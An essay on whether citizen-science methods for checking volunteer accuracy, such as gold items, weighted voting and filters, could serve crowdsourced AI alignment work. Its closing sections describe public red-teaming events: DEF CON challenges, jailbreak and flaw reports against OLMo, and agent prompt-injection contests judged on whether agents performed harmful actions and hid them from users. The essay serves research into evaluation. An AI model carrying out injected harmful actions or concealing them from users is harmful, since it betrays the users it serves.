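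That is a large improvement, although the study had no untrained group to show how much people would have improved anyway. The improvement also took a lot of work, and many trainees still fell short of the standard for observers, which was to identify at least 80% of the birds in the final test and pass a field assessment. Those who didn't qualify could write down what the observer called out.

Farr and colleagues then compared 283 surveys by 15 volunteers with 283 by three professional biologists at the same places and similar times of the season. The professionals identified 11.4 species per survey and the volunteers 10.0. The volunteers noticed the birds but had more trouble identifying them, writing "unknown bird" 366 times, against 130 times for the professionals. They had most trouble with groups known to be difficult. For instance, the professionals recorded five times as many Wilson's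 warblers.

Volunteers and experts gave almost identical estimates of the distances to the birds. The volunteers counted more birds, 28.0 per survey against the experts' 24.5. Farr and colleagues report no significant difference because the p-value was 0.02 and they had set a strict threshold of 0.01. The difference would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, which Aceves-Bueno and colleagues used. Nobody knows how many birds were there, so it's unclear which group's count was more accurate.

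An "unknown" does less damage than a wrong name, since researchers can allow for missing identifications in their analysis. But offering the option can lose useful information. Snapshot Serengeti left out an "I don't know" button because students who tested an early version used it too much, and even a guess can distinguish a small nocturnal animal from a large antelope. For red-team data, an "unsure" button would probably be worth having only if experts can review the unsure cases.

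### Language tasks

Klie, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied volunteers working with text, which is closer to chatbot transcripts than photographs or birdsong are. In *Lessons Learned from a Citizen Science Project for Natural Language Processing*, they asked unpaid volunteers to relabel part of a dataset that paid workers had already labelled. Each item paired two statements from a debate, and the volunteer had to say whether they supported or opposed each other, or whether the pair made no valid argument. In two months, 98 people gave 1,481 answers covering about 8% of the dataset.

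Accuracy varied with how volunteers had heard of the project. With three broad label categories, volunteers from university courses matched the reference labels 92% of the time, those from mailing lists 90%, and those from Twitter 85%. Those from LinkedIn matched 69% of the time, but there were only four of them. Voting did not contribute to these results, since most items had only one or two answers.

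These are good results for unpaid people reading text, but they need two qualifications. Klie and colleagues had advertised on mailing lists for language and machine-learning researchers, and 55 of the 98 volunteers came from mailing lists, so most of the crowd was much closer to volunteering professionals than to the general public. The reference labels also came from the original paid crowd, after adjudication, and not from experts, so a mistake that the volunteers shared with the paid workers would have counted as correct. The study gives good evidence that volunteers can replace paid workers on this task, but weaker evidence that they can replace experts.

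Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, used a reference closer to expert judgement. Hartmann, a linguist, collected 174 uses of "they" from Reddit and sorted them by whether the word referred to several people, to no particular person (as in "any expert worth their salt"), or to one specific person. A colleague with expertise in linguistics sorted them too, and the two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.83. Then 73 people labelled 48 examples each, after reading a 250-word explanation and working through ten practice items. All were paid, and all were women aged 20 to 27, a group Hartmann expected to be good at the task.

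| Group | Number of people | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers who declared skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Online workers who declared no such skills | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with high marks in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

The declared skills made no difference. Hartmann suspects that the recruitment platform's category was too vague to pick out people who had studied linguistics. If so, the result is better evidence about self-declared skills than about real expertise. The students did better than the online workers, even though nearly all of them spoke English as a second language. But there were only seven students, and their lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). This is at most weak evidence that choosing people by their marks works better than asking them what they know.

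Voting also improved accuracy here. The students and self-declared experts averaged about 70% individually, but when Hartmann combined their answers, the most common answer was right 86.2% of the time. About a dozen people judged a typical example, so voting should have reached more than 90% if their errors had been independent.

At least one shared error came from the instructions. They classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but they also said that statements applying to all members of a group were generic, and many people followed that rule instead. The problem affected only three items, so it explains a small part of the errors. People's comments on their choices revealed it, and Hartmann later revised the categories.

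The best AI model in the study, Kimi K3 with web search, scored 94.5%, well above the human vote. Only one person did better, a student who scored 95.7% on a smaller set of examples. For sorting text into fixed categories, a project should check whether volunteers add anything to a good model's labels before asking for thousands of them. Volunteers may be more useful for finding faults in the categories. Hartmann observes that AI models tend to follow their instructions even when those are inconsistent, while people often work out the underlying logic and depart from the instructions.

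### Which tasks suit volunteers

The same volunteers can be excellent at one question and mediocre at another. The figures below for plants, trees and crabs come from studies that Kosmala and colleagues collected, and those for debate statements come from Klie and colleagues.

| Task | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying plants | Easy species: 82% | Hard species: 65% |
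| Identifying street trees | Genus: 94% | Species: 79% |
| Examining crabs (seventh-grade pupils) | Species: 95% | Sex: 80% |
| Comparing debate statements (university courses) | Three categories: 92% | Five categories: 82% |

In each row, accuracy falls by 10 to 17 points when the question requires a finer distinction. For example, the five categories for debate statements separate support from mild support. Most of the trouble with jackals and warblers also came from having to tell similar things apart. Volunteers should therefore be better at deciding whether a chatbot's reply contains a street address, which they should do well, than whether it is mildly or seriously manipulative. Similarly, checking whether a passage mentions a weekday is easier than checking whether a feature responds to weekdays or to deadlines.

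A project can use this by asking volunteers for the coarser judgement. If a researcher only needs to know whether a reply breaks a rule, asking volunteers to grade the severity of the violation as well adds errors for no benefit. When the finer distinction matters, volunteers could make the coarse judgement and specialists could make the finer one.

Practice seems to matter too, but its effect is harder to measure. Newcomers to Snapshot Serengeti averaged 78.5%, while most people who had classified hundreds of images scored over 90%. Some of that gap may exist because people who found the task difficult gave up. Aceves-Bueno and colleagues estimated that training raised agreement with professionals by about 22 percentage points and that specialised knowledge raised it by about 10. They also found that agreement was 68 points higher among people with an economic or health interest in the result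 than among general volunteers.

These estimates deserve little weight individually. The statistical model behind them explains only about a fifth of the variation. For a trained group with a personal stake in a marine survey, its figures add up to about 150% agreement, which is impossible. People who volunteered repeatedly did 13 points worse than those who took part once, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that practice helps. Before-and-after tests like the one in Salt Lake City are stronger evidence for training.

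Testing people on the task itself is more reliable than asking about their background. The bird survey accepted people as observers only after they passed a test, and a red-teaming project could likewise test volunteers on gold items, including some difficult ones.

Volunteers in these studies chose from lists, counted or estimated distances. They were not asked to write anything that others would have to judge. The results therefore apply to judging chatbot replies and to testing feature labels, but they provide very little evidence about whether volunteers can invent good attacks or write sound test questions.

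### Unpublished failures and fallible experts

Published studies may overrepresent the projects that worked. Klebel, Traag and colleagues (2025), in *The academic impact of Open Science*, counted 46 studies with favourable findings on the quality of citizen science data, 24 with neutral or mixed findings and 8 with unfavourable ones. They also cite a survey in which just 12% of projects had contributed data to peer-reviewed articles, and projects with poor data presumably publish less. About three quarters of the studies that Aceves-Bueno and colleagues reviewed had trained their volunteers, and most had set out to test data quality, so their organisers probably took more care than usual.

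Some published comparisons are unfavourable to volunteers. *The impact of RHDV-K5 on rabbit populations in Australia* (2019) reported that estimates of rabbit population growth were 32% lower at sites monitored by volunteers than at sites monitored by professionals, and that the chance of detecting rabbits varied far more between the volunteers' sites. Because the two groups monitored different sites, some of the gap may reflect real differences between the rabbit populations.

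Some evidence also comes from volunteers' routine work rather than specially arranged trials. *Accuracy of long-term volunteer water monitoring data* (2020) compared existing records from a long-running statewide programme with professional data and found excellent agreement. But those volunteers were certified and followed fixed quality procedures, so this too was a favourable case.

Selective publication is a good reason to distrust the share of favourable papers, and the 51% to 62% of comparisons that met the minimum standards is probably somewhat high too. It affects comparisons between tasks within one project much less. A project whose volunteers were bad at everything might go unpublished, but that would not make giraffes look easier to identify than jackals. The evidence about which tasks are difficult is therefore stronger than the evidence about how accurate an average project is.

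Treating experts as error-free usually makes volunteers look less accurate than they are. Suppose a volunteer and an expert are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions, so the volunteer will appear 82% accurate.

Experts can also make mistakes. Kosmala and colleagues cite one study in which experienced observers in aircraft saw only 68% of the moose known to be present, and another in which professionals correctly identified 88% of target plants. *Revealing biases in insect observations* (2024) warns that pooled assessments of citizen science often overlook the quality of the professional data.

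In Snapshot Serengeti, when several experts counted the animals in the same photographs, they agreed on the number only 74% of the time. The volunteers' combined count agreed with an expert's 75% of the time. The volunteers would have failed the 80% standard, even though they agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

Fallible experts can also make volunteers look better than they are, because comparing the two groups won't reveal mistakes that both make. Experts can make mistakes when writing test questions, so an answer key needs checking before anyone uses it to grade volunteers. Kosmala and colleagues recommend measuring how much professionals differ among themselves whenever a project compares them with volunteers. In red-teaming, at least two experts should judge the same replies separately before anyone scores volunteers against any of them.

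## How running citizen science projects check and weight contributions

Projects usually compare their data with experts' answers after collecting it. Until then, organisers have to decide which contributions to accept, mostly without knowing the right answers. In *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data*, Baker, Drury and colleagues (2021) looked for information on how 259 ecological schemes do this and found it for only 142. Older schemes, smaller schemes and schemes that don't ask for a photo or other evidence were less likely to explain their methods. Some of them probably check records informally, but people who use the data can't tell whether they do.

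The 142 schemes mainly used three methods to check records, and some used more than one. In expert review, a specialist looks at the records. In community consensus, several participants judge the same record. In automatic filtering, each record is compared with a rule, such as one based on where and when a species normally occurs.

| Method | Schemes using it | What it needs | What happens as records multiply |
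|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | 118 | Specialists for every region and subject | Queues grow, and records in fields without a specialist wait longest |
| Community consensus | 24 | Lasting evidence, such as a photo, and many participants | More people share the work, but obscure cases still need experts |
| Automatic filters | 14 | Past data or rules written by experts | Checking another record costs almost nothing, but a person must look at each one flagged |

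All 14 schemes with filters also used another method. An older survey by Wiggins, Newman and colleagues (2011), *Mechanisms for Data Quality and Validation in Citizen Science*, found a similar pattern among 60 projects, most of them North American. Expert review was the most common check, used by 77% of projects. In 23%, several participants repeated or rated the same work. Automatic filters for unusual reports were used by 18%, and only two projects used gold items.

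These figures don't show that expert review works best, because nearly all the projects in the survey collected observations outdoors. Once a bird has flown away, for example, other volunteers can't check the sighting. According to Wiggins and colleagues, projects whose volunteers sort stored images or text mostly rely on repeated judgements instead. Chatbot transcripts, feature labels and test questions are all stored text, so alignment projects have more choice of method than most of the surveyed projects had.

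### Space Warps: learning whom to trust from planted images

Volunteers on Space Warps look for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them into arcs or multiple images. In the project's first search, about 37,000 volunteers examined about 430,000 images (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015, *Space Warps*). The astronomers expected roughly one lens in every 5,000 images, so lenses were far rarer than the harmful replies in the earlier examples.

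To measure the volunteers' accuracy, the team planted images it already knew the answers to. Some were survey images with arcs added to simulate lenses, and others were survey images that experts had found to contain no lens. At first, two in every five images were planted, and this fell to one in ten as a volunteer gained experience. Volunteers learned immediately whether they had classified a planted image correctly. The site also reminded them that real lenses were rare, so that the frequent simulations wouldn't lead them to see lenses where there were none.

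The software used these results to estimate two probabilities for each volunteer: how often she marks a lens when there is one, and how often she passes over an image without one. Both start at 0.5, so a newcomer's vote initially has no effect. Each vote on a real image then changes the odds that it contains a lens:

$$\frac{P(\text{lens} \mid \text{vote})}{P(\text{no lens} \mid \text{vote})} = \frac{P(\text{lens})}{P(\text{no lens})} \times \frac{P(\text{vote} \mid \text{lens})}{P(\text{vote} \mid \text{no lens})}$$

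Suppose a volunteer has marked 18 of 20 simulated lenses and wrongly marked one of 20 empty images. Leaving aside a small correction for short track records, she is 0.90/0.05 = 18 times as likely to say "lens" when an image contains one as when it doesn't. The starting probability that an image contains a lens is 0.0002, or odds of 1 to 4,999. If she says "lens", the odds rise to 18 to 4,999, still only 0.36%. The table continues the calculation for volunteers as good as her and for volunteers who are right 75% of the time on both kinds of image.

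| "Lens" votes in a row | Volunteers like her | Volunteers right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.36% | 0.06% |
| 2 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 54% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 1.6% |

An image became a candidate when its probability reached 95%, and the software withdrew it from the site if the probability fell below one in ten million. Four good volunteers in a row could make an image a candidate or get it withdrawn, whereas weaker volunteers would need eleven unanimous votes to make it a candidate. In practice, an image typically needed about ten classifications.

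Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, the nightly calculation in Space Warps estimated volunteers' skill only from the planted images, so volunteers who made the same mistake could not raise one another's skill estimates.

With weighted votes, the system found about 90% of the simulated lenses with very few false alarms. When Marshall and colleagues reran the analysis with every vote counting equally, it never reached 80% in the first stage, or 60% in a harder second stage. A later search, *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI)*, published in 2020, planted real lenses as well as simulated ones. Volunteers recognised 49 of the 52 known lenses, and the three they missed were all hard ones.

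The planted images predicted false alarms less well. Volunteers' results on them implied that about 15% of the candidates from the first stage would be real. But the first stage produced 3,381 candidates from a survey that the team expected to contain about 90 lenses, so the true share was probably only a few percent. This is probably because the team had deliberately kept lookalikes, such as merging galaxies and spiral arms, out of the planted empty images, so those images didn't test whether volunteers could reject them.

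In the second stage, the project dealt with this by having experts review some of the first-stage candidates and using the ones they rejected as the new empty images. A crowd's false alarms are a good source of gold items that can fool volunteers.

Marshall and colleagues also looked at why the system missed simulated lenses. In about 60% of a sample of misses, inexperienced volunteers had cast most of the votes, and each vote moved the probability so little that it drifted downwards by chance. Occasionally, one slip by a highly rated volunteer pushed an empty image over the threshold. Limiting how far a single vote can move an item's probability would help with such slips but slow decisions.

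Just 1% of the volunteers, or 375 people, made 90% of the contribution, by a measure that combines skill with the number of images classified. The results of a red-teaming project with thousands of registered volunteers might likewise depend on the habits and blind spots of a few hundred.

An alignment project could copy this method if it could make enough convincing gold items. For red-team data, researchers could insert a customer's address into a harmless reply. Subtle manipulation would be harder to plant, because the researchers themselves might disagree about whether an example counted. For evaluation items, they could change the answer key for a sound question and see whether reviewers noticed.

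Known answers are most plentiful for feature labels, because a computer can measure whether any passage activates the feature. However, a volunteer who uses a label to predict activation may be wrong because the label is wrong, so her errors measure her skill only if the label is already known to be good.

### Gravity Spy: promotion and proposals for new categories

Glitches are bursts of noise that disturb the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors. Gravity Spy's volunteers sort pictures of them into classes such as Whistle and Koi Fish. A beginner choosing among all twenty original classes would probably make many mistakes, so the project introduces the classes gradually. The steps below come from the project's design paper, *Gravity Spy* (2016).

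1. A machine classifier gives each picture a probability of belonging to each class.
2. Beginners see pictures that the classifier has confidently put in one of two distinctive classes. They can also answer "none of the above".
3. At first, 40% of their pictures are gold items that experts have labelled. The share falls as they get these right.
4. The software records how often each volunteer recognises each class. Volunteers who pass a threshold move up a level, where they see more classes and less clear pictures.
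5. A picture leaves the project once the classifier and the volunteers together are confident enough. If they can't settle it, it goes to more advanced volunteers and eventually to experts.

The organisers first planned to save effort by using the classifier's confident answers as gold items. Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also called *Gravity Spy*, report that this worked poorly because the classifier was sometimes confidently wrong. People running an alignment project will be tempted to use a strong AI model's answers in the same way, but they would then be marking volunteers down for noticing the model's mistakes, which may be the most useful thing volunteers could do.

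Zevin and colleagues tested the levels by giving some newcomers every class at once and others the staged training. The staged group was more accurate and classified significantly more pictures. It may have been more accurate partly because it started with clearer pictures and fewer options. Still, the experiment suggests that tests and levels don't have to drive volunteers away. But most volunteers never get far enough to benefit. The median number of classifications per volunteer was two, although the average was 235.

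Gravity Spy also lets volunteers propose new classes, which is closer to inventing a feature label than to choosing from a list. The proposer supplies a name, a description, a typical example and a collection of similar pictures, which a search tool helps find across the whole dataset. *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data through detector characterization* (2021) explains that the proposer must show that the class is distinct from existing ones and common enough to matter. A LIGO scientist then decides whether to accept the proposal.

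In one case, volunteers and LIGO scientists independently found the same new class, which the volunteers called Crown and the scientists called Fast Scattering. Zevin and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on either group's examples gave comparable results. This is one success among more than 30 proposals, but it is good evidence that volunteers can find new categories and not just apply existing ones.

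Reviewing proposals was much harder to scale than counting votes. Some proposals waited many months because reviewers had to check that each proposed class was real and still relevant, and explain any rejection. The project trained students to help, but they became busy or left. Some volunteer moderators knew as much about the detectors as the students did, but lacked access to LIGO's internal records.

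The same form of proposal would suit feature labels, with near misses added to the examples. A computer could do much of the review by testing the label on new text. A proposed new type of attack would need more expert time, since someone has to decide whether it differs from known attacks. Test questions would need even more, because someone has to verify the answer to each one. Levels are easier to transfer. Volunteers could start by looking for street addresses in chatbot replies and move on to manipulation only after passing gold items on that task.

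### eBird: sending unusual records to reviewers

eBird collects lists of birds that people have seen. For each region, local experts, who are also volunteers, set the largest number of each species that they would expect at each time of year. If a list exceeds one of these limits, the software flags the record and asks the observer for details. As eBird explains in its guidance, a flagged record stays out of the public data until a volunteer reviewer has accepted it. If the evidence is too weak, the record remains on the observer's own list as "unconfirmed".

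Filters greatly reduce expert work. *Emergent Filters* (Kelling, Yu and colleagues, 2011) reports that people submitted almost 18 million observations in 2010. The filters flagged 4% of them, or 720,000, and reviewers marked 1.5% of those as invalid. Even so, the records were overwhelming the network of more than 450 reviewers.

By 2018, eBird had more than 1,300 reviewers. *Improving Data Quality in eBird* (Kelling, 2018) reports that they had checked almost 23 million records in about 190,000 hours, or about 30 seconds per record. They were validating 57% of the records they evaluated. This is hard to compare with the earlier 1.5%, because a record that isn't validated isn't necessarily wrong.

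A filter of this kind catches only mistakes that produce a surprising record, so it does not flag a report that mistakes one common bird for another. Organisers can adjust the limits when they know that people confuse two particular species. The Vermont Center for Ecostudies gives the example of the red-headed woodpecker, which beginners often report when they have seen the more common red-bellied woodpecker. Reviewers may tighten the filter for red-headed woodpeckers during events that attract many new birdwatchers. Whenever someone changes a filter, the software rechecks the region's old records against it.

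Kelling and colleagues tested whether past data could replace the experts' limits. In one county in New York State, their automatic filter flagged more than 3,000 observations, while the expert's filter flagged 750. They then used a statistical model to rate the observers, and proposed automatically accepting unusual records from those with high ratings, who made up ten of the 36. Less experienced observers more often reported American tree sparrows too early in the autumn, probably because they had confused them with chipping sparrows, so the ratings seem to reflect real differences in skill. However, nobody would check the highly rated observers' unusual records for mistakes.

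In red-teaming, a filter might flag a reported success if the model had refused hundreds of similar requests. Researchers should check flagged successes rather than reject them, because an unusual success may be exactly what they want. They can check more easily than eBird's reviewers, since they can often resend the message. Similar filters could flag feature labels whose predictions don't match the measured activity, and test questions on which the best volunteers disagree with the answer key.

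Reviewers would be harder to find for an alignment project. Birdwatching already had many skilled amateurs, and eBird recruits many of its reviewers through partner organisations around the world. Far fewer people have practised applying a safety policy to chatbot replies. An alignment project would probably have to train its own reviewers, perhaps by promoting volunteers as Gravity Spy does.

### iNaturalist: agreement among people who choose what to judge

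On iNaturalist, people post photos or sound recordings of wild organisms and others help identify them. Under the rules in iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment* (2025), an observation usually becomes "Research Grade" when more than two thirds of its identifiers agree on the species. Two matching identifications are enough if nobody disagrees, and one can be the observer's own. The observation also needs a date, a location and evidence of a wild organism.

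iNaturalist's rule gives beginners and specialists equal votes. The site's *Identification Quality Experiment Update* (2017) calls its threshold "pretty naive" and considers using people's past accuracy. It also raises the risks that scores could turn identification into a competition and that users might lose patience with grades they couldn't understand.

Yet the simple rule seems to work well. When iNaturalist had more than 2,750 validators check a sample of 10,000 observations, the average accuracy of Research Grade records was 95%. Equal votes did badly in Space Warps, but that project asked newcomers to judge whatever image came next, and nearly all the images were empty. iNaturalist's users can choose to identify only the organisms they know. The 95% also excludes observations that never reached Research Grade, which presumably include many of the difficult ones.

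An alignment project could therefore let volunteers skip items, as long as it didn't treat the items they settled as typical of the rest. It should not show volunteers earlier answers, as iNaturalist does with identifications, because that makes the votes less independent. The two-thirds rule could work for verdicts on chatbot replies and answers to test questions, but it would work for feature labels only if volunteers chose between existing labels instead of writing their own.

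iNaturalist also allows the community to reopen a decision. An observation can lose its Research Grade status if later identifiers disagree, or if someone used AI to add, remove or replace parts of the picture. Red-team organisers face a similar problem with edited transcripts. They can largely avoid it by running the model on their own site and keeping the logs, instead of accepting screenshots.

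### Hiding the task inside a game

Most citizen science projects attract people who already like science. *Borderlands Science* reached a much larger group by putting a scientific task inside a popular commercial video game. Players solve puzzles that line up genetic sequences of microbes from human samples so that matching parts fall in the same columns. *Improving microbial phylogeny with citizen science within a mass-market video game* reports that more than 4 million players solved over 135 million puzzles after the April 2020 release. Combining their solutions gave better estimates of how the microbes are related than the best computational methods did.

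The *Borderlands Science* designers put the game first and then looked for a task that would fit it. An earlier game, *Phylo*, also hid most of the science from players. It turned the parts of a sequence alignment that a computer program had aligned with low confidence into puzzles, and evaluated players' solutions before putting them back into the alignment. Such a system can tolerate careless players because many others work on the same problem. *Playing the Data*, which draws on *Borderlands Science* and another game project, treats players' solutions as noisy strategies for researchers to combine.

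A game needs a score that it can calculate immediately, and players will try to raise that score whether or not doing so helps the science. Testing feature labels would work well as a game, because a player could guess which of several passages activates a feature and the game could compare the guess with a measurement. Red-teaming would work only where a computer can detect success, for example when a chatbot reveals a secret word, and researchers may learn little from it about other failures. Writing test questions would work badly, because a game that rewarded questions a model gets wrong would also reward questions with wrong answers in the key.

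### Dividing the work with machines

Space Warps, Gravity Spy and Snapshot Serengeti all run on Zooniverse, a website that hosts citizen science projects. About a third of its active projects now use machine learning, according to Zooniverse's *AI Ethics Framework* (2026). Some use it to remove blank images before volunteers start. Others have volunteers correct the model's answers or review only the cases it flags as unusual. The framework also tells volunteers not to use chatbots to help them classify unless a project explicitly allows it, because the researchers want human judgement.

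Giving the easy cases to a machine saves a lot of work, but beginners learn from those cases. According to the framework, fewer people will be able to take part if only the hard cases remain. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Science* (Fortson, Crowston and colleagues, 2024) adds that volunteers may have fewer chances to notice something unexpected. It also cites a study in which novice birdwatchers learned less when they used an AI identification app. A project that needs skilled volunteers next year should therefore leave some easy cases for newcomers, even if a model could handle them.

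For red-team data, a model could screen out obvious refusals, leaving volunteers to judge the rest. For feature labels, a model could write the label and volunteers could look for passages that contradict it. For test questions, a model could find duplicates and check simple facts. In each case, volunteers should also see a random sample of what the model accepted or removed. Otherwise nobody will find the model's confident mistakes, the kind that spoiled Gravity Spy's first gold items.

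Machine learning can also help explain why volunteers disagree. In Jovian Vortex Hunter, at least ten people looked at each of 68,322 pictures of Jupiter's clouds and marked whether it contained a vortex, a turbulent region or cloud bands. In *Understanding Confusion*, Sankar, Mantha and colleagues (2024) focused on the 9,650 pictures in which 30% to 70% of people saw a vortex. They trained a neural network on the pictures and the votes. The network grouped similar pictures, and another technique highlighted the parts of a picture that led to each classification.

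The split votes had several causes. In 3,962 of the pictures, most people agreed that there was a turbulent region, and such regions contain swirls that look like small vortices. Even specialists find it hard to tell the two categories apart. Other pictures showed a vortex only 10 to 15 pixels across, or part of the Great Red Spot without its centre. A larger picture might help in those cases, but it wouldn't resolve disagreements about what counts as a vortex.

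The network could not measure how much of the disagreement came from the volunteers' own skill or knowledge, a problem Sankar and colleagues leave to future work. Gold items can partly solve it. If volunteers who do well on difficult gold items still disagree about a new item, more training probably won't help. The cause may be a vague rule about harmful replies, a feature that responds to two different things, or a test question with two defensible answers. If the dissenters are mostly people who do badly on the gold items, giving their votes less weight is reasonable.

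## Records of public red-teaming events

Since 2023, several organisations have invited large groups of outsiders to look for failures in AI models. The records of these events are the most direct evidence on whether a crowd can produce useful red-team data. However, few participants were ordinary volunteers. Most were hackers, security researchers or invited experts, and nearly all the events offered prizes.

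### DEF CON 2023

In August 2023, attendees of DEF CON, an annual hacking convention in Las Vegas, could test models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to the organisers' announcement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). Participants chose among 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, make an arithmetic mistake or give false information about the law. Anyone who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation for grading.

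The organisers' presentation of the initial data, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, reports 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions. It gives an acceptance rate of 45.39%, but 2,702 is 42.3% of 6,384. The reported rate would be right if graders had ruled on only about 5,950 submissions, though the presentation doesn't mention any ungraded ones. It also gives an average of 3.82 conversations per person, while its totals imply 7.8.

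Press coverage of the final report doesn't explain the mismatch. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* describes the 2,702 as "submissions", and its 45% figure is the success rate for legal misinformation alone. The raw counts are probably more reliable than the stated percentage, so the best estimate of the acceptance rate is 42%.

By that figure, graders rejected most of the submissions that contributors believed were successful. But they accepted 58 of the three prize-winners' 72 submissions, or 81%, so the winners were more prolific than most and also better at recognising a success. An organiser could use contributors' past acceptance rates to decide whose submissions to check first.

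Acceptance rates also varied widely between challenges. According to ITPro Today, they were 76% for faulty arithmetic and 61% for invented places, but 24% for getting a model to call one group of people less valuable than another and 20% for getting it to excuse human rights violations. The models may have been worse at arithmetic than at refusing offensive requests, but a wrong sum is also much easier to recognise than an excuse for human rights violations. The acceptance rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

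The results also combine data from very different systems. According to the final report's summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some developers supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with extra layers of protection. The dataset doesn't include which developer's model produced each reply. Researchers can therefore use it to study the kinds of failure people found, but not to measure how safe any one model was.

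### One bad reply or a systematic flaw

The organisers of the 2024 event asked for stronger evidence. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people submitted 200 "flaw reports" about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and won $7,400 of a possible $10,000. Each report had to show that OLMo departed from its model card, a document describing what the model is for and how well it performs. A panel drawn mainly from the developer and its safety partner decided whether each problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the card.

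A single bad reply rarely meets that standard. In an account for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the prize-winner Colin Shea-Blymyer gives the example of a claim that the model will refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. A model that refuses exactly 95% still answers one such question in 20.

Suppose somebody asks a model 20 representative questions to test the claim that it refuses 95% of such questions. If it answers one, that is no evidence against the claim, because a model with that refusal rate would answer at least one of the 20 about 64% of the time. If it answers five, the claim is probably false, because such a model would answer five or more only about 0.3% of the time.

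This reasoning fails if people report only their successes. Someone who asked 400 questions could present 20 bad replies as a pattern, although 20 in 400 is exactly the rate the card allows. The organisers prevented this by logging every prompt and reply, so the panel could see how often the model had behaved properly. In several cases, the logs also showed that a report's argument didn't match its own data. But logging cannot make the questions representative, because participants still choose what to ask.

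The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that the author had shown one example of a known type of failure, without evidence that it happened more often than the card implied. Many attendees came from computer security and applied that field's standard, by which a single working attack is normally enough to prove that a system is vulnerable. The organisers had deliberately given them little guidance.

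To keep people interested, the panel began offering payments during the first day of $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. Participants responded with many single-prompt "jailbreaks", which get around a model's safeguards. At the end of that day, the panel stopped paying $50 for these and began paying for a jailbreak only if its author could demonstrate a more general failure.

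The changes annoyed some people. One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected his single examples, and again when it stopped paying for them. But he kept talking to the panel, learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and eventually earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. This is only one case, but it suggests that beginners need some recognition for incomplete work, with a limit on how much of it they can submit.

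### Learning what counts as evidence

Shea-Blymyer's first submission was also a jailbreak. The adjudicators suggested improvements, and the submission earned a bounty after Shea-Blymyer added some statistics. The next day's instructions required hundreds of samples at the higher level, which confused Shea-Blymyer at first. After talking to an organiser and doing some reading, Shea-Blymyer realised the aim was to find fault with the model card, not just the model.

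The card didn't say whether people could rely on the model for legal advice. Shea-Blymyer found that the model readily gave such advice, some of it about laws that don't exist. He submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each produced a false answer. The panel replied that the report was promising but needed 20 different prompts. Shea-Blymyer wrote 12 more and won the grand prize for the best single submission. The developer then changed the card to warn against using the model for legal advice.

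Shea-Blymyer was new to flaw reporting but not to AI. McGregor and colleagues describe a participant, evidently the same person, as having a background in policy research and testing neural networks. An amateur might have needed much more help. The account is still encouraging, because Shea-Blymyer needed to learn the standard of evidence, which organisers can teach. A worked example with one rejected and one accepted report would probably have saved both sides a lot of time.

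### The work of judging

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes judges evaluating the reports by hand, nonstop, all weekend. At 200 reports in two days, the same panel would have needed about two months to evaluate the 6,384 submissions from 2023, although those were simpler to judge.

The panel also needed specialist knowledge. It consulted legal experts and had to work out whether a particular chemical formula was dangerous. Some replies were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, or only in some cultures, and people often disagree about such cases. McGregor and colleagues think they managed partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds and sent similar reports. A more varied crowd might find more kinds of failure, but it would need a wider range of judges.

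On the second day, the organisers required reports to be in English because the judges had struggled to grade replies in languages such as Japanese and Korean. While reviewing reports, the judges also discovered that the model's safety filter was set more permissively than expected, so some of the failures probably reflected how the organisers had set up the system.

Volunteers could take over part of this work. McGregor and colleagues say the most useful addition would have been a way for contributors to label each reply, for example as safe or unsafe. Other volunteers could then check a sample of the labels using Galaxy Zoo's voting methods. Experts would still have to decide whether the flaw mattered, but they wouldn't have to read hundreds of replies to find out how often it occurred.

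### When programs and models decide

Automated judging allows much larger events. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending an email or buying something. More than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. AI systems made the initial judgements, and participants could appeal to human experts. The UK's AI Security Institute helped calibrate the automated judge and handled the appeals, according to Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition.

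Gray Swan held another competition, with a $40,000 prize pool, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe in more detail. After the removal of duplicates, 464 people had made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, a success had to pass two tests:

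1. A computer program checked whether the agent had carried out the specified harmful action, such as changing a particular file.
2. A model judge read the agent's final reply and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including whether the reply hid what had happened from the user.

The first test, which uses a program, is more trustworthy than the second, which relies on a model's judgement, because an agent either changed the file or didn't. The program can still get the result wrong if it looks for the wrong thing, but researchers can find and fix such errors. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both tests, seven used only the program and two used only the model judge.

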